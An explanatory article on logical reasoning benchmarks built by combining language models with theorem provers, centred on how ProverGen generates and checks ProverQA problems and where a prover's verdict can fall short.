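# Logical reasoning benchmarks generated by language models and checked by theorem provers

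## First-order logic, theorem provers and the benchmarks before ProverQA

A logical reasoning benchmark is a collection of short problems with known answers, used to measure how well a language model draws conclusions. A typical problem gives a handful of facts and rules in English and asks whether another statement follows from them. People can write these problems by hand, or programs can assemble them from sentence templates. In a newer method, a program builds the problem in logical symbols, a theorem prover (software that searches for a formal proof of one formula from others) computes the answer, and a language model writes the problem in English. The central example is ProverQA, a set of 1,500 problems that Qi, Ma and colleagues generated with a framework called ProverGen (*Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, 2025).

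The symbols belong to first-order logic, a formal language for statements about individuals, their properties and the relations between them.

### Facts, rules and symbols

Take a small problem about a woman named Nora. It has four premises, which the solver must accept as given:

- Nora plays the violin.
- Nora does not drive to work.
- Everyone who plays the violin reads music.
- Nora either drives to work or cycles to work, but not both.

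The statements about the violin and about not driving are facts, because each says that Nora has or lacks one property. The statements about violinists and about her journey are rules, which connect facts. In first-order logic, a predicate expresses a property and is written as a symbol followed by an individual's name in brackets, so Violin(nora) stands for "Nora plays the violin". A predicate can also take two names, as in Teaches(nora, sam). Connectives join such formulas, and quantifiers make them apply to everyone or to at least one person instead of a named individual.

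| Symbol | Reading | Formula | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬ | not | ¬Drives(nora) | Nora does not drive to work. |
| ∧ | and | Violin(nora) ∧ Sings(nora) | Nora plays the violin and sings. |
| ∨ | inclusive or | Violin(nora) ∨ Sings(nora) | Nora plays the violin or sings, or both. |
| ⊕ | exclusive or | Drives(nora) ⊕ Cycles(nora) | Nora either drives or cycles to work, but not both. |
| → | if-then | Violin(nora) → ReadsMusic(nora) | If Nora plays the violin, she reads music. |
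| ∀ | for every | ∀x (Violin(x) → ReadsMusic(x)) | Everyone who plays the violin reads music. |
| ∃ | for at least one | ∃x (Violin(x) ∧ Drives(x)) | Someone who plays the violin drives to work. |

The if-then of logic is weaker than the if-then of ordinary speech. A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. If Nora did not play the violin, the rule about violinists would hold whether or not she read music, so we could not use it to infer whether she did. A → B is therefore equivalent to ¬A ∨ B ("not A, or B"), a form that provers often use.

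English "or" poses a different problem because it has two meanings. A host who offers tea or coffee usually means only one of them, while an official who asks for a passport or an identity card will accept both. Logic has a separate symbol for each meaning. Qi and colleagues use the exclusive or (⊕) in their problems instead of equivalence (≡, "if and only if"). A ⊕ B is true when A and B have different truth values, which is exactly when A ≡ B is false.

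### Entailment and the three labels

The goal of a problem is the statement that the solver has to judge. The premises entail the goal when the goal holds in every situation in which all the premises hold. These situations include implausible ones, and ordinary words such as "tall" can have any meaning in them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives the example "Tom is tall and thin", which entails "Tom is tall" whatever "tall" and "thin" mean. Any English speaker would accept the step from "Tom is thin" to "Tom is not overweight", but it is not a formal entailment because it depends on what the words mean. A prover works on the symbols alone, so it can reach that conclusion only if some premise links thinness to weight.

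ProverQA and several other benchmarks use three labels. A goal is True if the premises entail it, False if they entail its negation, and Uncertain (Unknown in some papers) if they entail neither. "Nora reads music" is True. "Nora does not cycle to work" is False, because she must either drive or cycle and she does not drive. "Nora sings" is Uncertain, because all four premises can hold whether or not she sings. Uncertain is as definite an answer as the other two, since it means that both situations are possible.

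This way of assigning labels is the open-world reading, in which a missing fact may be true or false. In the closed-world reading, anything the premises neither state nor imply is false. People read a railway timetable this way when they see no 3 a.m. train listed and conclude that none runs. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, used the closed-world reading for RuleTaker, an early benchmark of this kind. In one of their problems, Bob is big and round, and one rule is that anyone young and round is kind. They label "Bob is kind" False only because nothing in the problem states or implies that Bob is young. An open-world benchmark would label the same goal Uncertain.

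The choice of reading also determines how new premises affect a label. Under the closed-world reading, adding "Bob is young" changes the label from False to True. Under the open-world reading, a new premise can change an Uncertain label to True or False, but it cannot change a True or False label as long as the premises remain consistent. Under this reading, a generator can therefore add distractors (facts or rules that the intended proof does not need) to a problem labeled True or False without changing the label, but a poorly chosen distractor can make an Uncertain label wrong.

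### Proof by refutation

Nobody can inspect every possible situation one by one, so provers test entailment indirectly. Prover9 (2009) "always works by refutation", according to its manual. It adds the negation of the goal to the premises and tries to derive a contradiction. If it succeeds, no situation makes the premises true and the goal false, which means the premises entail the goal.

For the goal "Nora reads music", the prover needs three lines:

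1. Violin(nora), a premise.
2. ¬Violin(nora) ∨ ReadsMusic(nora), the rule about violinists applied to Nora and rewritten with "or".
3. ¬ReadsMusic(nora), the negated goal.

Line 2 contains two alternatives, and line 1 rules out one of them, leaving ReadsMusic(nora). This contradicts line 3, which completes the proof. An introductory example in the Prover9 (2009) manual has the same form, with George, men and mortality in place of Nora, violins and music.

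To label a goal, one runs such a search for both the goal and its negation. A proof of the goal gives True, and a proof of the negation gives False. Uncertain is harder to establish because it requires that neither proof exists. According to teaching slides from EPFL, first-order logic is complete but undecidable, which means that every entailed goal has a finite proof, but no algorithm can determine for every goal whether it is entailed. When no proof exists, a prover may run forever, so reaching a time limit does not by itself show that there is no proof. Better evidence comes from a program that constructs a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the premises hold and the goal fails.

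Undecidability is unlikely to be a problem for simple benchmarks. In *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) checked formulas from PrOntoQA, a benchmark generated from templates. These formulas fall within a decidable part of first-order logic, and the prover took less than a second to decide each entailment.

Three such programs recur in the literature. Prover9 is a prover for first-order and equational logic. McCune (2005) presented it in *Release of Prover9* together with Mace4, which searches for finite counterexamples. According to the Prover9 home page, Jeffrey Machado and Larry Lesyna substantially revised both programs in March 2026. Vampire, in development since 1994, is a fast first-order prover that can also build finite models, which are small situations in which a set of formulas holds. Microsoft Research's *Z3*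 is a solver for satisfiability modulo theories. It looks for a way to make a set of formulas true when some of their symbols have fixed meanings, such as those of arithmetic.

### Problems from templates

Clark and colleagues built RuleTaker to test whether a language model could learn to apply rules written in English. Their generator randomly draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules in logical form. It applies the rules to the facts repeatedly until no new conclusions appear, and records how many steps each conclusion took. It then turns conclusions into questions with the answer True, and statements it could not derive into questions with the answer False. For variety, it also negates some statements and swaps their labels.

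In the last step, each rule is put into English using one of three patterns, which yield sentences such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind", "All rough people are green" and "Big people are rough". The rules can join conditions with "and" but not with "or", whether inclusive or exclusive. Clark and colleagues produced five datasets this way, each with 100,000 questions, with up to five steps of inference.

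RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was trained on questions of up to three steps and correctly answered 98.9% of a test set that went up to five. Clark and colleagues then tested it on wording from outside the templates, using facts and rules that crowdworkers had rephrased. A model trained only on template English scored 66% on these problems, so a model can do very well on template problems and still lose much of its accuracy when the wording changes. Training on the paraphrases as well raised accuracy to 98%. Free rewording can also add content. For example, one worker changed "Bob is cold" to "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold", which adds the snow, the sitting and the crying.

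*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) rebuilt the RuleTaker problems in a closed-world version and an open-world version, and repaired several faults in the originals. For instance, a bug in one checking routine had let through a few sets of rules that allowed more than one valid assignment of truth values, so some questions about them had no single correct answer. A template benchmark is therefore only as exact as its generator's code, but a fault of this kind is systematic, and programmers can correct it by fixing the code and running the generator again.

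ProofWriter also includes every proof of every conclusion. Some questions at depth five have more than 3,000 proofs, so the number of steps in a problem depends on which proof one counts. For RuleTaker, Clark and colleagues had used the shallowest proof.

PrOntoQA, which Saparov and He (2022) introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, uses even simpler logic. Its generator creates a chain of three to ten concepts, such as cat, carnivore and mammal, and attaches properties to some of them. It then places an individual on the chain ("Fae is a cat") and moves up it for the desired number of steps. Each step applies modus ponens, the inference from "Every cat is a carnivore" and "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore". Each question concerns either the final conclusion or its negation, so the answer is always True or False and, as McGinness and Baumgartner point out, is the same under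 the open-world and closed-world readings.

Saparov and He generated these plain sentences from a fixed grammar so that a program could turn a model's written reasoning back into formulas and check each step. The generator can also replace real concepts with fictional ones, or state false relations between real ones, so a model gains nothing from remembering that cats are carnivores.

### Problems written by experts

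For *FOLIO*, Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had students and researchers trained in logic write the problems, with each sentence in English and as a formula. The writers started from random Wikipedia pages for 304 of the 487 sets of premises. For the other 183, they received abstract patterns that combined several syllogisms ("All M are P. All S are M.") and filled them with real-life content.

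The premises of one of the problems list six types of wild turkey, state that Tom is a wild turkey, and rule out every type for him except Ocellated. The conclusion "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is therefore True. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown, since no premise mentions Joey.

To limit ambiguity, the writers reserved "either … or" for the exclusive or and expressed the inclusive or as "A or B", adding "or both" only where it seemed important. Where a proof relied on common sense, they added the missing knowledge as a premise, for example that if place X is in place Y and Y is in place Z, then X is in Z. An inference engine from a Stanford course then checked the syntax of the formulas and computed the labels.

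Creating FOLIO took 980 hours, or about two hours for each set of premises, and yielded 1,430 goals. Its vocabulary has 4,351 words, compared with RuleTaker's 101, and its most common reasoning depth is four. Experts wrote the problems, but in *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) report errors in 22 of the 204 validation problems they examined. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the English of the template benchmarks "rather inauthentic" and also find FOLIO "conspicuously stilted", citing a problem about eels whose premises include "Nothing that breathes is paper".

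Templates can produce any number of problems, with labels that follow mechanically from the formulas, but their sentences are monotonous and they cover a narrow range of rules. Hand-written problems have more varied wording and rules, but they are few and expensive. Qi and colleagues add that a fixed, public set is hard to renew once its contents have leaked into the training data of new models. Because many of FOLIO's premises are true in the real world, a model may also answer some questions from memory without reasoning.

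### Dividing the work

By 2023 researchers had paired language models with provers to solve reasoning problems. In LINC, built by Olausson and colleagues, a language model translates the English premises and goal into formulas. Prover9 then does all the deduction and returns True, False or Uncertain. Translation is the weak point, because if a formula drops or distorts part of a sentence, even a valid proof can give the wrong answer.

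Qi and colleagues reversed this arrangement to generate problems. Language models write fluent, varied English but become less reliable over long chains of inference, while provers handle long chains reliably but produce no prose. For each ProverQA problem, Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, first invents a background story. Prover9 then works out the truth values while the problem is still a set of formulas. Finally, the language model translates the formulas into English that fits the story.

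## How ProverGen generates a problem and its proof

The goal in one medium-difficulty problem that Qi and colleagues print in full is "Sawyer is a successful dancer". The table lists the eight premises given to the solver, in their printed order and slightly shortened. The letters f and d are placeholders that each stand for a single fact. The generator works with placeholders until the last stage, when the language model gives each one a meaning.

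| | Premise | Placeholder form | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone who dances the waltz or the tango, but not both, has good dance skills. | (d1 ⊕ d2) → f1 | distractor |
| 2 | Sawyer has charisma. | f2 | step 3 |
| 3 | Sawyer is a performer. | f5 | step 2 |
| 4 | If Sawyer has good dance skills and charisma, he is a successful dancer. | (f1 ∧ f2) → f3 | step 3 |
| 5 | Sawyer is a musician or a poet, but not both. | f4 ⊕ f6 | step 1 |
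| 6 | Alice is a poet. | none | distractor |
| 7 | Sawyer is a poet. | f6 | step 1 |
| 8 | If Sawyer is a performer, he is skilled at dancing or a musician, but not both. | f5 → (f1 ⊕ f4) | step 2 |

The proof has three steps:

1. Sawyer is a poet, and he cannot be both a poet and a musician, so he is not a musician.
2. He is a performer, so he is either skilled at dancing or a musician. He is not a musician, so he has good dance skills.
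3. He has good dance skills and charisma, so he is a successful dancer.

The label is therefore True. Step 2 works only if the reader takes "skilled at dancing" and "has good dance skills" to be the same fact, which they are in the formulas.

### The background story

For each problem, a program draws a name at random from public lists of baby and pet names, and a keyword from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Here the name was Sawyer and the keyword was "elegant". Llama 3.1 70B receives both and writes a category, such as "human" or "cat", and a story of at most 150 words. The prompt includes three worked examples. Jack and "swift" lead to a story about a street cat, Amy and "success" to one about the founder of a technology company, and Bella and "loyal" to one about a golden retriever who finds a lost boy.

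Qi and colleagues add the name and keyword because language models struggle to produce varied text of good quality without guidance. They cite earlier research, including a study of ChatGPT's jokes. If the prompt is the same each time, the model tends to produce the same likely stories. A random keyword changes which stories are likely. One story in the later prompts is about Colt, a botanist who studies the Avicenniaceae, a family of mangrove plants. A model would be unlikely to write about that subject without a keyword.

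In the printed problems, the solver sees only the premises, not the story. The story is meant to suggest vocabulary, but it does so only loosely, because the translation prompt allows the model to choose predicates that have little to do with it.

### Building the proof backwards

The next stage produces the logic skeleton, the symbolic form of the problem before anyone writes it in English. It is a tree with the goal at its root, and the generator builds it as follows:

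1. Choose a truth value for the goal. For Sawyer, f3 is True.
2. Sample a rule that connects the goal to new facts, such as (f1 ∧ f2) → f3.
3. Use Prover9 to find values for the new facts that support the goal. Here f1 and f2 must both be True.
4. Treat a new fact as the next thing to prove, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the proof has the desired number of steps.

For f1 (good dance skills), the generator samples the rule f5 → (f1 ⊕ f4). This rule makes f1 True if Sawyer is a performer (f5 is True) and not a musician (f4 is False). To make f4 False, the generator can use f4 ⊕ f6 with f6 True (Sawyer is a poet). The three rules and the facts at the ends of the branches (f2, f5 and f6) become premises. The tree is the proof when read from the ends of the branches back to the root, so the generator does not have to look for one afterwards.

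According to the README of OpenDataLab's *ProverGen*, the official code, the program takes its rules from a file of candidates. Once it has more than a set number of facts, it may supply a fact directly instead of deriving it, with a probability that the user chooses. This can produce an uneven tree like Sawyer's, in which charisma is a premise but good dance skills take two steps to prove.

Users also choose how often the goal is True, False or Uncertain. The README gives 40, 30 and 30 percent as an example. Another setting controls how many goals are single facts and how many are rules, such as "If Sawyer has charisma, he is a successful dancer." The example for this setting is 70 percent facts and 30 percent rules.

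### What Prover9 receives

Qi and colleagues write that Prover9 calculates the truth values of f1 and f2, but it could not derive these values from the rule and the goal alone. If Sawyer is a successful dancer, the rule (f1 ∧ f2) → f3 holds regardless of his skills and charisma.

The useful test runs in the opposite direction. It assumes values for the new facts and asks whether they and the rule together entail the desired value. For the rule about performers, the possibilities are:

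| Performer (f5) | Musician (f4) | What follows about good dance skills (f1) |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | True |
| True | True | False |
| False | True or False | nothing |

The tree requires f1, that Sawyer has good dance skills, to be True, so only the first row works. If the tree had required f1 to be False, the same rule could have produced that result with the values in the second row.

Some rules cannot prove a fact False. The rule (f1 ∧ f2) → f3 can never prove that f3 is False, whatever the values of f1 and f2, so a generator that needs a false fact has to use another rule. It can use an exclusive or, as it does for "Sawyer is not a musician". It can also make the fact the condition of an if-then rule whose conclusion is False. If f1 → f2 holds and f2 is False, then f1 must be False too. Qi and colleagues include this backward pattern in their hard problems, while the easy and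 medium proofs typically run from condition to conclusion.

Prover9 has two jobs in the pipeline. It finds truth values while the tree grows, and it later checks the complete set of premises, distractors included. Qi and colleagues do not print the query for either job, and the README does not give one. Wheeler, in *Demo for very simple types*, illustrates the general format of a Prover9 file, which has a list of assumptions followed by a list of goals. The assumptions in this demonstration are that Abraham Lincoln is human, that Tux is a penguin and that nothing is both. The goal is that Lincoln is not a penguin. In the same format, a query for the last step of Sawyer's proof could look like this:

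```
formulas(assumptions).
good_dance_skills(sawyer).
charisma(sawyer).
(good_dance_skills(sawyer) & charisma(sawyer))
    -> successful_dancer(sawyer).
end_of_list.

formulas(goals).
successful_dancer(sawyer).
end_of_list.
```

Prover9 would find a proof here. If we put a minus sign, which means "not", in front of either of the first two assumptions, no proof would exist. We can write an exclusive or in the file as a negated "if and only if".

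According to the README, users install a 2009 release of Prover9 and enter its location in the script that builds the skeletons. The README lists a language model among the settings for the translation script but not for the skeleton script. This suggests that Prover9 finishes processing the formulas before the model writes any premise in English.

### Backwards or forwards

ProverGen starts from the goal and works backwards, so each fact enters the problem because a rule requires it. Qi and colleagues believe that building forwards from premises to a conclusion often produces disconnected or contradictory facts. Their example is a character named Sawyer who is a poet, comes from Mars and is a large, fluffy Maine Coon cat. These facts would be hard to work into one proof.

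The advantage is clear when compared with drawing everything at random. Arkoudas and Batzoglou did this for one set of problems, in which the program generated both the premises and the goal as random combinations of logical operators. They then had to impose five conditions:

- All the formulas are different.
- The premises entail the goal.
- The goal no longer follows if any one premise is missing.
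- The goal contains no basic statement that is absent from the premises.
- The premises are consistent, and so is the negation of the goal.

To enforce the conditions on entailment, necessity and consistency, they used a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that make a set of formulas true. In ProverGen, the way a problem is built ensures much of this. The generator chooses each rule and its facts so that the fact above them follows. The truth values in Sawyer's tree also describe a possible situation (he is a performer and a poet, is not a musician, and so on) in which every premise of the proof holds, so those premises cannot contradict one another.

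The example of the cat from Mars is less convincing. Its three facts are an odd combination, but they contradict one another in formal logic only if some premise rules the combination out. The direction in which ProverGen builds the tree cannot prevent such oddities, because the facts are still blank placeholders at that point. The language model later fills them in with words such as "poet" and "musician". Sensible vocabulary depends mainly on that later stage, although the tree helps by giving the model facts that some rule already connects.

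*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) also describes a generator that works backwards, producing problems in the logic programming language Prolog. The generator starts with a statement that should be provable and writes a rule that concludes it. It then does the same for each of the rule's conditions until it reaches plain facts, within limits on depth and breadth. Each predicate has only one rule, so a solver never has to abandon one line of proof and try another. Each set of facts and rules comes with one provable and one unprovable query to keep the two answers balanced.

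This generator uses a restricted form of Prolog in which the conditions of a rule are all positive. Making every condition true is enough to prove the conclusion, so the generator does not need a prover to find truth values. ProverGen's rules also contain negation and exclusive or, which means a proof may require a fact to be false.

### Distractors

ProverGen adds two types of distractor. The simpler type is a fact or rule from the same subject area about another individual, such as "Alice is a poet". The predicates in the printed problems each describe one individual, so this fact implies nothing about Sawyer. A solver that confused the two names would make a mistake, but it would be harmless here because Sawyer is also a poet.

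The other type is a rule that mentions a fact from the proof but does not settle it. Qi and colleagues give the example (d1 ⊕ d2) → f1, where d1 is True and d2 is Uncertain. There are two cases:

- If d2 is True, d1 and d2 have the same truth value, so d1 ⊕ d2 is False. The rule then holds whether f1 is True or False.
- If d2 is False, d1 ⊕ d2 is True, and f1 must be True.

Both cases are possible, so f1 does not follow from the distractor. Qi and colleagues write that f1 remains Uncertain, but this applies only to the distractor alone. In the complete problem, f1 is True because the rule about performers proves it.

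The premise about waltz and tango in Sawyer's problem has this form. The premises do not state whether Sawyer dances either, so both d1 and d2 are open. Suppose they included "Sawyer practices waltz". A solver that treated every missing fact as false would assume that he does not dance the tango and conclude that he has good dance skills. The conclusion is correct but the step is invalid. Because the final answer would not reveal the error, a distractor like this can mislead a model without lowering its score.

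The program randomly picks the number of distractors of each type. The README describes a separate switch for each type, so users can generate problems with one type, both or neither.

### From placeholders to English

In the last stage, Llama 3.1 70B names the placeholders and turns the formulas into sentences. It receives the background story, the formula, a predicate that already has a name, and the sentence in which that predicate appeared. The prompt also contains three worked examples for each type of formula.

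One of these examples is about Moriarty, a Maine Coon cat who lives in a bookstore. An earlier rule has already introduced the predicate "is fluffy", and the next formula is ∀x (F7(x) → (is_fluffy(x) ∧ F8(x))). The sample answer fills F7 with "playful" and F8 with "love attention". It then gives two versions of the rule:

- Universal: "All playful cats are fluffy and love attention."
- Specific: "If Moriarty is playful, then he is both fluffy and loves attention."

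The word "cats" comes from the category the model assigned along with the story. A note in the prompt limits x to cats, but the formula has no predicate for being a cat. A reader therefore has to know that Moriarty is a cat to apply the universal sentence to him.

The prompt asks the model to choose names of at most five words, and the completed formula should express a common-sense rule about the real world. The model may not use the word "not". It also receives a list of forbidden predicates and may not use words with similar meanings. In Moriarty's case, the list has seven entries, including "is friendly", "brings joy" and "is calming".

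These restrictions matter because the prover works on symbols alone. If the model named both f1 and f4 "skilled at dancing" in Sawyer's problem, premise 8 would require a performer to be either skilled at dancing or skilled at dancing, but not both, which is impossible. Prover9 also treats synonyms such as "is calming" and "is soothing" as unrelated predicates, so it could accept a problem in which a cat is one and not the other, while a human reader would see a contradiction. The ban on "not" has a similar purpose, because the prover doesn't recognize a negation inside a predicate's name.

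After writing both versions of a rule, the model judges whether the universal one fits common sense. The problem uses the universal version if it does and the specific version if it doesn't. Qi and colleagues give the example "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both", which fails because people have many other professions. Sawyer's problem therefore limits the rule to Sawyer. The proof still works because it applies the rule only to him. All three rules in Sawyer's proof are specific, and the only universal rule in the problem is the distractor about waltz and tango.

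The language model judges whether a statement passes the common-sense test, and its prompt gives "All playful cats are fluffy" as an example that passes, even though some playful cats are hairless. A false premise like this does not affect the label, since the solver must accept the premises as given.

The program then shuffles the facts, rules and distractors together so that a model cannot rely on a fixed order. In Sawyer's problem, a distractor comes first. The first step of the proof uses premises 7 and 5, the second uses 3 and 8, and the third uses 2 and 4.

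### The automatic checks

Qi and colleagues describe three automatic quality checks. The first is a logical check, in which Prover9 takes the premises of the proof together with the distractors and confirms that they give the goal its intended truth value. Running the check on the full set matters because a distractor that is harmless alone could combine with other premises to settle a goal that should be Uncertain.

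During translation, the program also compares new predicates with those already in use, to avoid repeated or contradictory facts, and the language model checks each universal rule against common sense, as described above. The program can use the list of used predicates to catch exact repetitions, but recognizing synonyms or implausible rules depends on the same model that wrote them.

The remaining check compares each formula with its sentence. For poet(Sawyer), the program verifies that the name "Sawyer" and the predicate "poet" both appear in the English. This can catch a sentence that names the wrong person or omits a fact, but it doesn't test how the words are related. "Sawyer is not a poet" would pass, and so would an "either … or" sentence that has lost its "but not both". The second error is serious because many of the benchmark's proofs depend on exclusive or.

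If Sawyer's problem passed the comparison of words, that comparison must also allow some variation, since the text expresses one fact as both "skilled at dancing" and "has good dance skills". In addition to these automatic checks, Qi and colleagues checked a sample of 60 problems by hand.

### The finished benchmark

ProverQA has 1,500 problems, 500 at each of three levels: easy (one or two steps), medium (three to five) and hard (six to nine). Each problem comes with its premises in English, the matching formulas, a goal, a label and a step-by-step proof. Each step lists the facts and rule it uses and its conclusion, as in the proof about Sawyer.

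An appendix to *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) prints a complete record, which shows how these parts fit together. It concerns someone named Brecken:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| context | the premises: Brecken has experienced heartbreak, and he either has or has never experienced it, but not both |
| question | whether it is true, false or uncertain that Brecken has never experienced heartbreak |
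| options | A) True, B) False, C) Uncertain |
| answer | B |
| reasoning | a one-step proof in English |
| nl2fol | each English premise paired with its formula |
| conclusion_fol | the goal as a formula |

Besides scoring answers, researchers can use the benchmark's nl2fol field (for "natural language to first-order logic") to test a program that translates English into logic, or to check a model's reasoning against the formulas one step at a time.

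The record has no distractors, so the random number of distractors can evidently be zero. It also shows a gap in the naming rules, which ban "not" but don't stop the model from expressing negation with "never". The formulas therefore contain two separate predicates, has_experienced_heartbreak and has_never_experienced_heartbreak. A human reader can answer the question from the first premise alone, but Prover9 treats the two names as unrelated, so it needs the second premise to prove that they exclude each other.

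The same code can also produce new problems from existing ones. For a separate training set, Qi and colleagues generated 5,000 problems at each level and turned each step of the proofs into a new question. One such question might be whether Sawyer is a musician. They also replaced some conclusions with random facts to create goals labeled Uncertain. These methods enlarged the pool to 50,000 problems, and the team drew 5,000 of them for training.

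Other researchers can run the generator with different settings or another language model, which makes it easier to replace problems that have leaked into training data. The generator can also produce problems beyond the original three difficulty levels. For the 2026 paper that prints Brecken's record, researchers used the framework to generate 128 problems harder than those in ProverQA's hard set.

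## What the prover's check guarantees

When a ProverQA problem passes Prover9's final check, its label is correct for the formulas that Prover9 received. The label is also correct for the English problem if each sentence means the same as its formula, but Prover9 cannot test this because it receives no English. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether ProverQA's problems keep their logic when they are converted into English. Their own framework, *QMFOL*, also combines a prover with a language model, and it adds a round-trip check that translates the text back into logic and tests the label again.

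A sentence can differ from its formula by leaving something out, such as the words "but not both", or by adding something, because words have meanings that symbols lack. Zheng and colleagues print a problem with a premise that makes every natural number a multiple of 2. Its goal, that no natural number is a Mersenne number, is labeled Unknown. A model answered True because Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1 and are therefore odd. Zheng and colleagues count this as an error, since none of the premises define Mersenne numbers. The label is right for the formulas, in which "Mersenne" is only a name, but a reader who knows the word has information the prover lacked.

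A mismatch that loses content can change a True or False label to Uncertain, because weaker premises entail less. One that adds content strengthens the premises, so it can change Uncertain to True or False.

### One changed connective

Sawyer's problem shows how little has to change. Premise 5 is that Sawyer is a musician or a poet, but not both. The table compares this with the inclusive version:

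| Musician | Poet | Musician ⊕ poet | Musician ∨ poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True |
| True | False | True | True |
| False | True | True | True |
| False | False | False | False |

The two connectives differ only in the first row. Another premise is that Sawyer is a poet, which leaves the first and third rows. The exclusive or rules out the first, so Sawyer is not a musician, while the inclusive or allows both rows, so he may or may not be one.

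The rest of the proof works only if he is not a musician. If he is one, the rule about performers implies that he lacks good dance skills, and no premise makes him a successful dancer. Changing one connective therefore changes the goal from True to Uncertain.

The same change in premise 8, the rule about performers, would not break the proof. Premise 5 would still establish that Sawyer is not a musician, so "skilled at dancing or a musician, or both" would still imply that Sawyer is skilled at dancing. A proof needs the exclusive or only when it infers that one alternative is false because the other is true.

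In the condition of a rule, omitting "but not both" instead makes the rule stronger. Under Premise 1, anyone who dances the waltz or the tango, but not both, has good dance skills. Without "but not both", the rule also covers people who dance both. If a problem stated that Sawyer dances both and gave no other information about his skills, the omission would change "Sawyer has good dance skills" from Uncertain to True.

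### Proofs from contradictory premises

If someone adds the premise "Sawyer is a musician" to the original problem, it contradicts the premises that he is a poet and that he cannot be both a poet and a musician, so the premises cannot all be true. Premises entail a goal if the goal is true in every situation where all the premises are true. Here there are no such situations, so the premises entail every goal, including that Sawyer is a successful dancer, that he is not one, and that Alice is a pilot. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, and a proof that depends on it is vacuous.

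When the premises contradict each other, a prover that works by refutation can easily prove any goal, because it can derive a contradiction without using the negated goal.

When the premises contradict each other, the label depends on the order of the tests. A typical procedure returns True if it can prove the goal, tries the negation only if that fails, and returns Uncertain if both fail, so it always returns True for contradictory premises. *Prove What You Can* describes this happening with ProverQA problems that a language model had translated into contradictory formulas, in some cases because it misread "either … or".

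If a generator checks its own problems with this procedure, a contradiction in the premises will produce a result that does not match an intended label of False or Uncertain. If the intended label is True, the problem will pass despite the contradiction. Qi and colleagues do not say in which order ProverGen runs its tests or whether it tests the premises for consistency.

To test whether the premises contradict each other, one gives them to the prover without a goal and has it try to derive a contradiction. If it succeeds, the problem is unusable. Showing that the premises are consistent requires a model, a situation in which they all hold, and a program such as Mace4 can search for one. Another warning sign is a proof of both the goal and its negation, which is possible only if the premises contradict each other. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a language model that checks for this when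 it uses the solver Z3, then confirms the contradiction by testing the premises alone.

The *SZS Ontology*, a standard set of terms for prover results used by the TPTP library of test problems, also marks the difference. "Theorem" means that the goal holds in every model of the premises, which is vacuously true if the premises have no model. "SatisfiableAxiomsTheorem" also requires the premises to have at least one model, while "ContradictoryAxioms" means that they have none. A benchmark that records only "Theorem" therefore does not rule out vacuous proofs.

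*Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) uses a different filter. The goal may not introduce new predicates or names, and the proof must use every premise. This catches many vacuous proofs, but not all. For example, the premises "Nora sings and drives" and "Nora does not sing" contradict each other, so they prove the goal "Nora does not drive". This vacuous proof passes the filter because the goal introduces nothing new and the contradiction uses both premises. The filter would also reject sound ProverQA problems, because their distractors are premises that the proof does not use.

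Other generators make sure that the premises are consistent before choosing a goal. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) uses Z3 to select sets of three to five premises that can all be true together. *Automated Theorem Generation in First-Order Logic by Construction from Triangular Standard Contradictions* (2026) starts with a contradictory set of formulas and removes part of it so that the rest is consistent. For example, "a", "a → b" and "not b" cannot all be true together. Removing "not b" leaves two consistent premises that entail b, which can serve as the goal.

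ProverGen's tree similarly protects the premises of the intended proof, but it doesn't include the distractors, so the full set of premises and distractors still needs testing.

### Certifying an Uncertain label

If the premises are consistent, one proof establishes that a goal is True or False. The best evidence that a goal is Uncertain is a pair of situations in which all the premises hold, one where the goal is false (a countermodel to the goal) and one where it is true (a countermodel to its negation).

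The following pair of situations works for the version of Sawyer's problem with the inclusive "or" in premise 5. In both, Sawyer is a poet and a performer, has charisma, and dances neither the waltz nor the tango.

| | Musician | Good dance skills | Successful dancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | False | True | True |
| Second situation | True | False | False |

Anyone can check these situations against the premises one by one, without trusting the program that found them. They also show that the premises are consistent, so a problem with contradictory premises cannot be certified as Uncertain this way. TPTP defines the result "NoConsequence" by exactly this pair of conditions.

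A failed search for a proof is weaker evidence, and its value depends on why the search stopped. The Prover9 manual lists exit codes that a script can read after each run:

| Exit code | Reason for stopping | What it shows about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prover9 found the requested number of proofs | the premises entail it |
| 1 | syntax error or bug | nothing |
| 2 | Prover9 ran out of things to try | no proof exists, if the search was complete |
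| 3 | memory limit | nothing |
| 4 | time limit | nothing |

"Complete" here means that the prover's settings excluded no steps that a proof might need. A script that treated every nonzero code as "no proof" would label a goal Uncertain after two timeouts, or after two runs on a file with a missing bracket. TPTP distinguishes these cases by listing "Timeout" and "GaveUp" as reasons why a prover has no result.

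Qi and colleagues mention neither a time limit nor a search for countermodels, although Prover9 comes with Mace4, a program that searches for them. The Prover9 manual recommends trying Mace4 first, since finding a counterexample can prevent a long and futile search for a proof.

Countermodels in these benchmarks can be very small. Rabern and colleagues ask language models to construct them, and give the example of an argument from "Everything that is F is G" and "a is G" to "a is F". Two individuals are enough to refute it if both are G, only the first is F, and a names the second. A solver's verdict that a conclusion does not follow puts no limit on the size of a countermodel, so Rabern and colleagues ran a separate program on all 300 of their countermodel problems and found that none needed more than three individuals.

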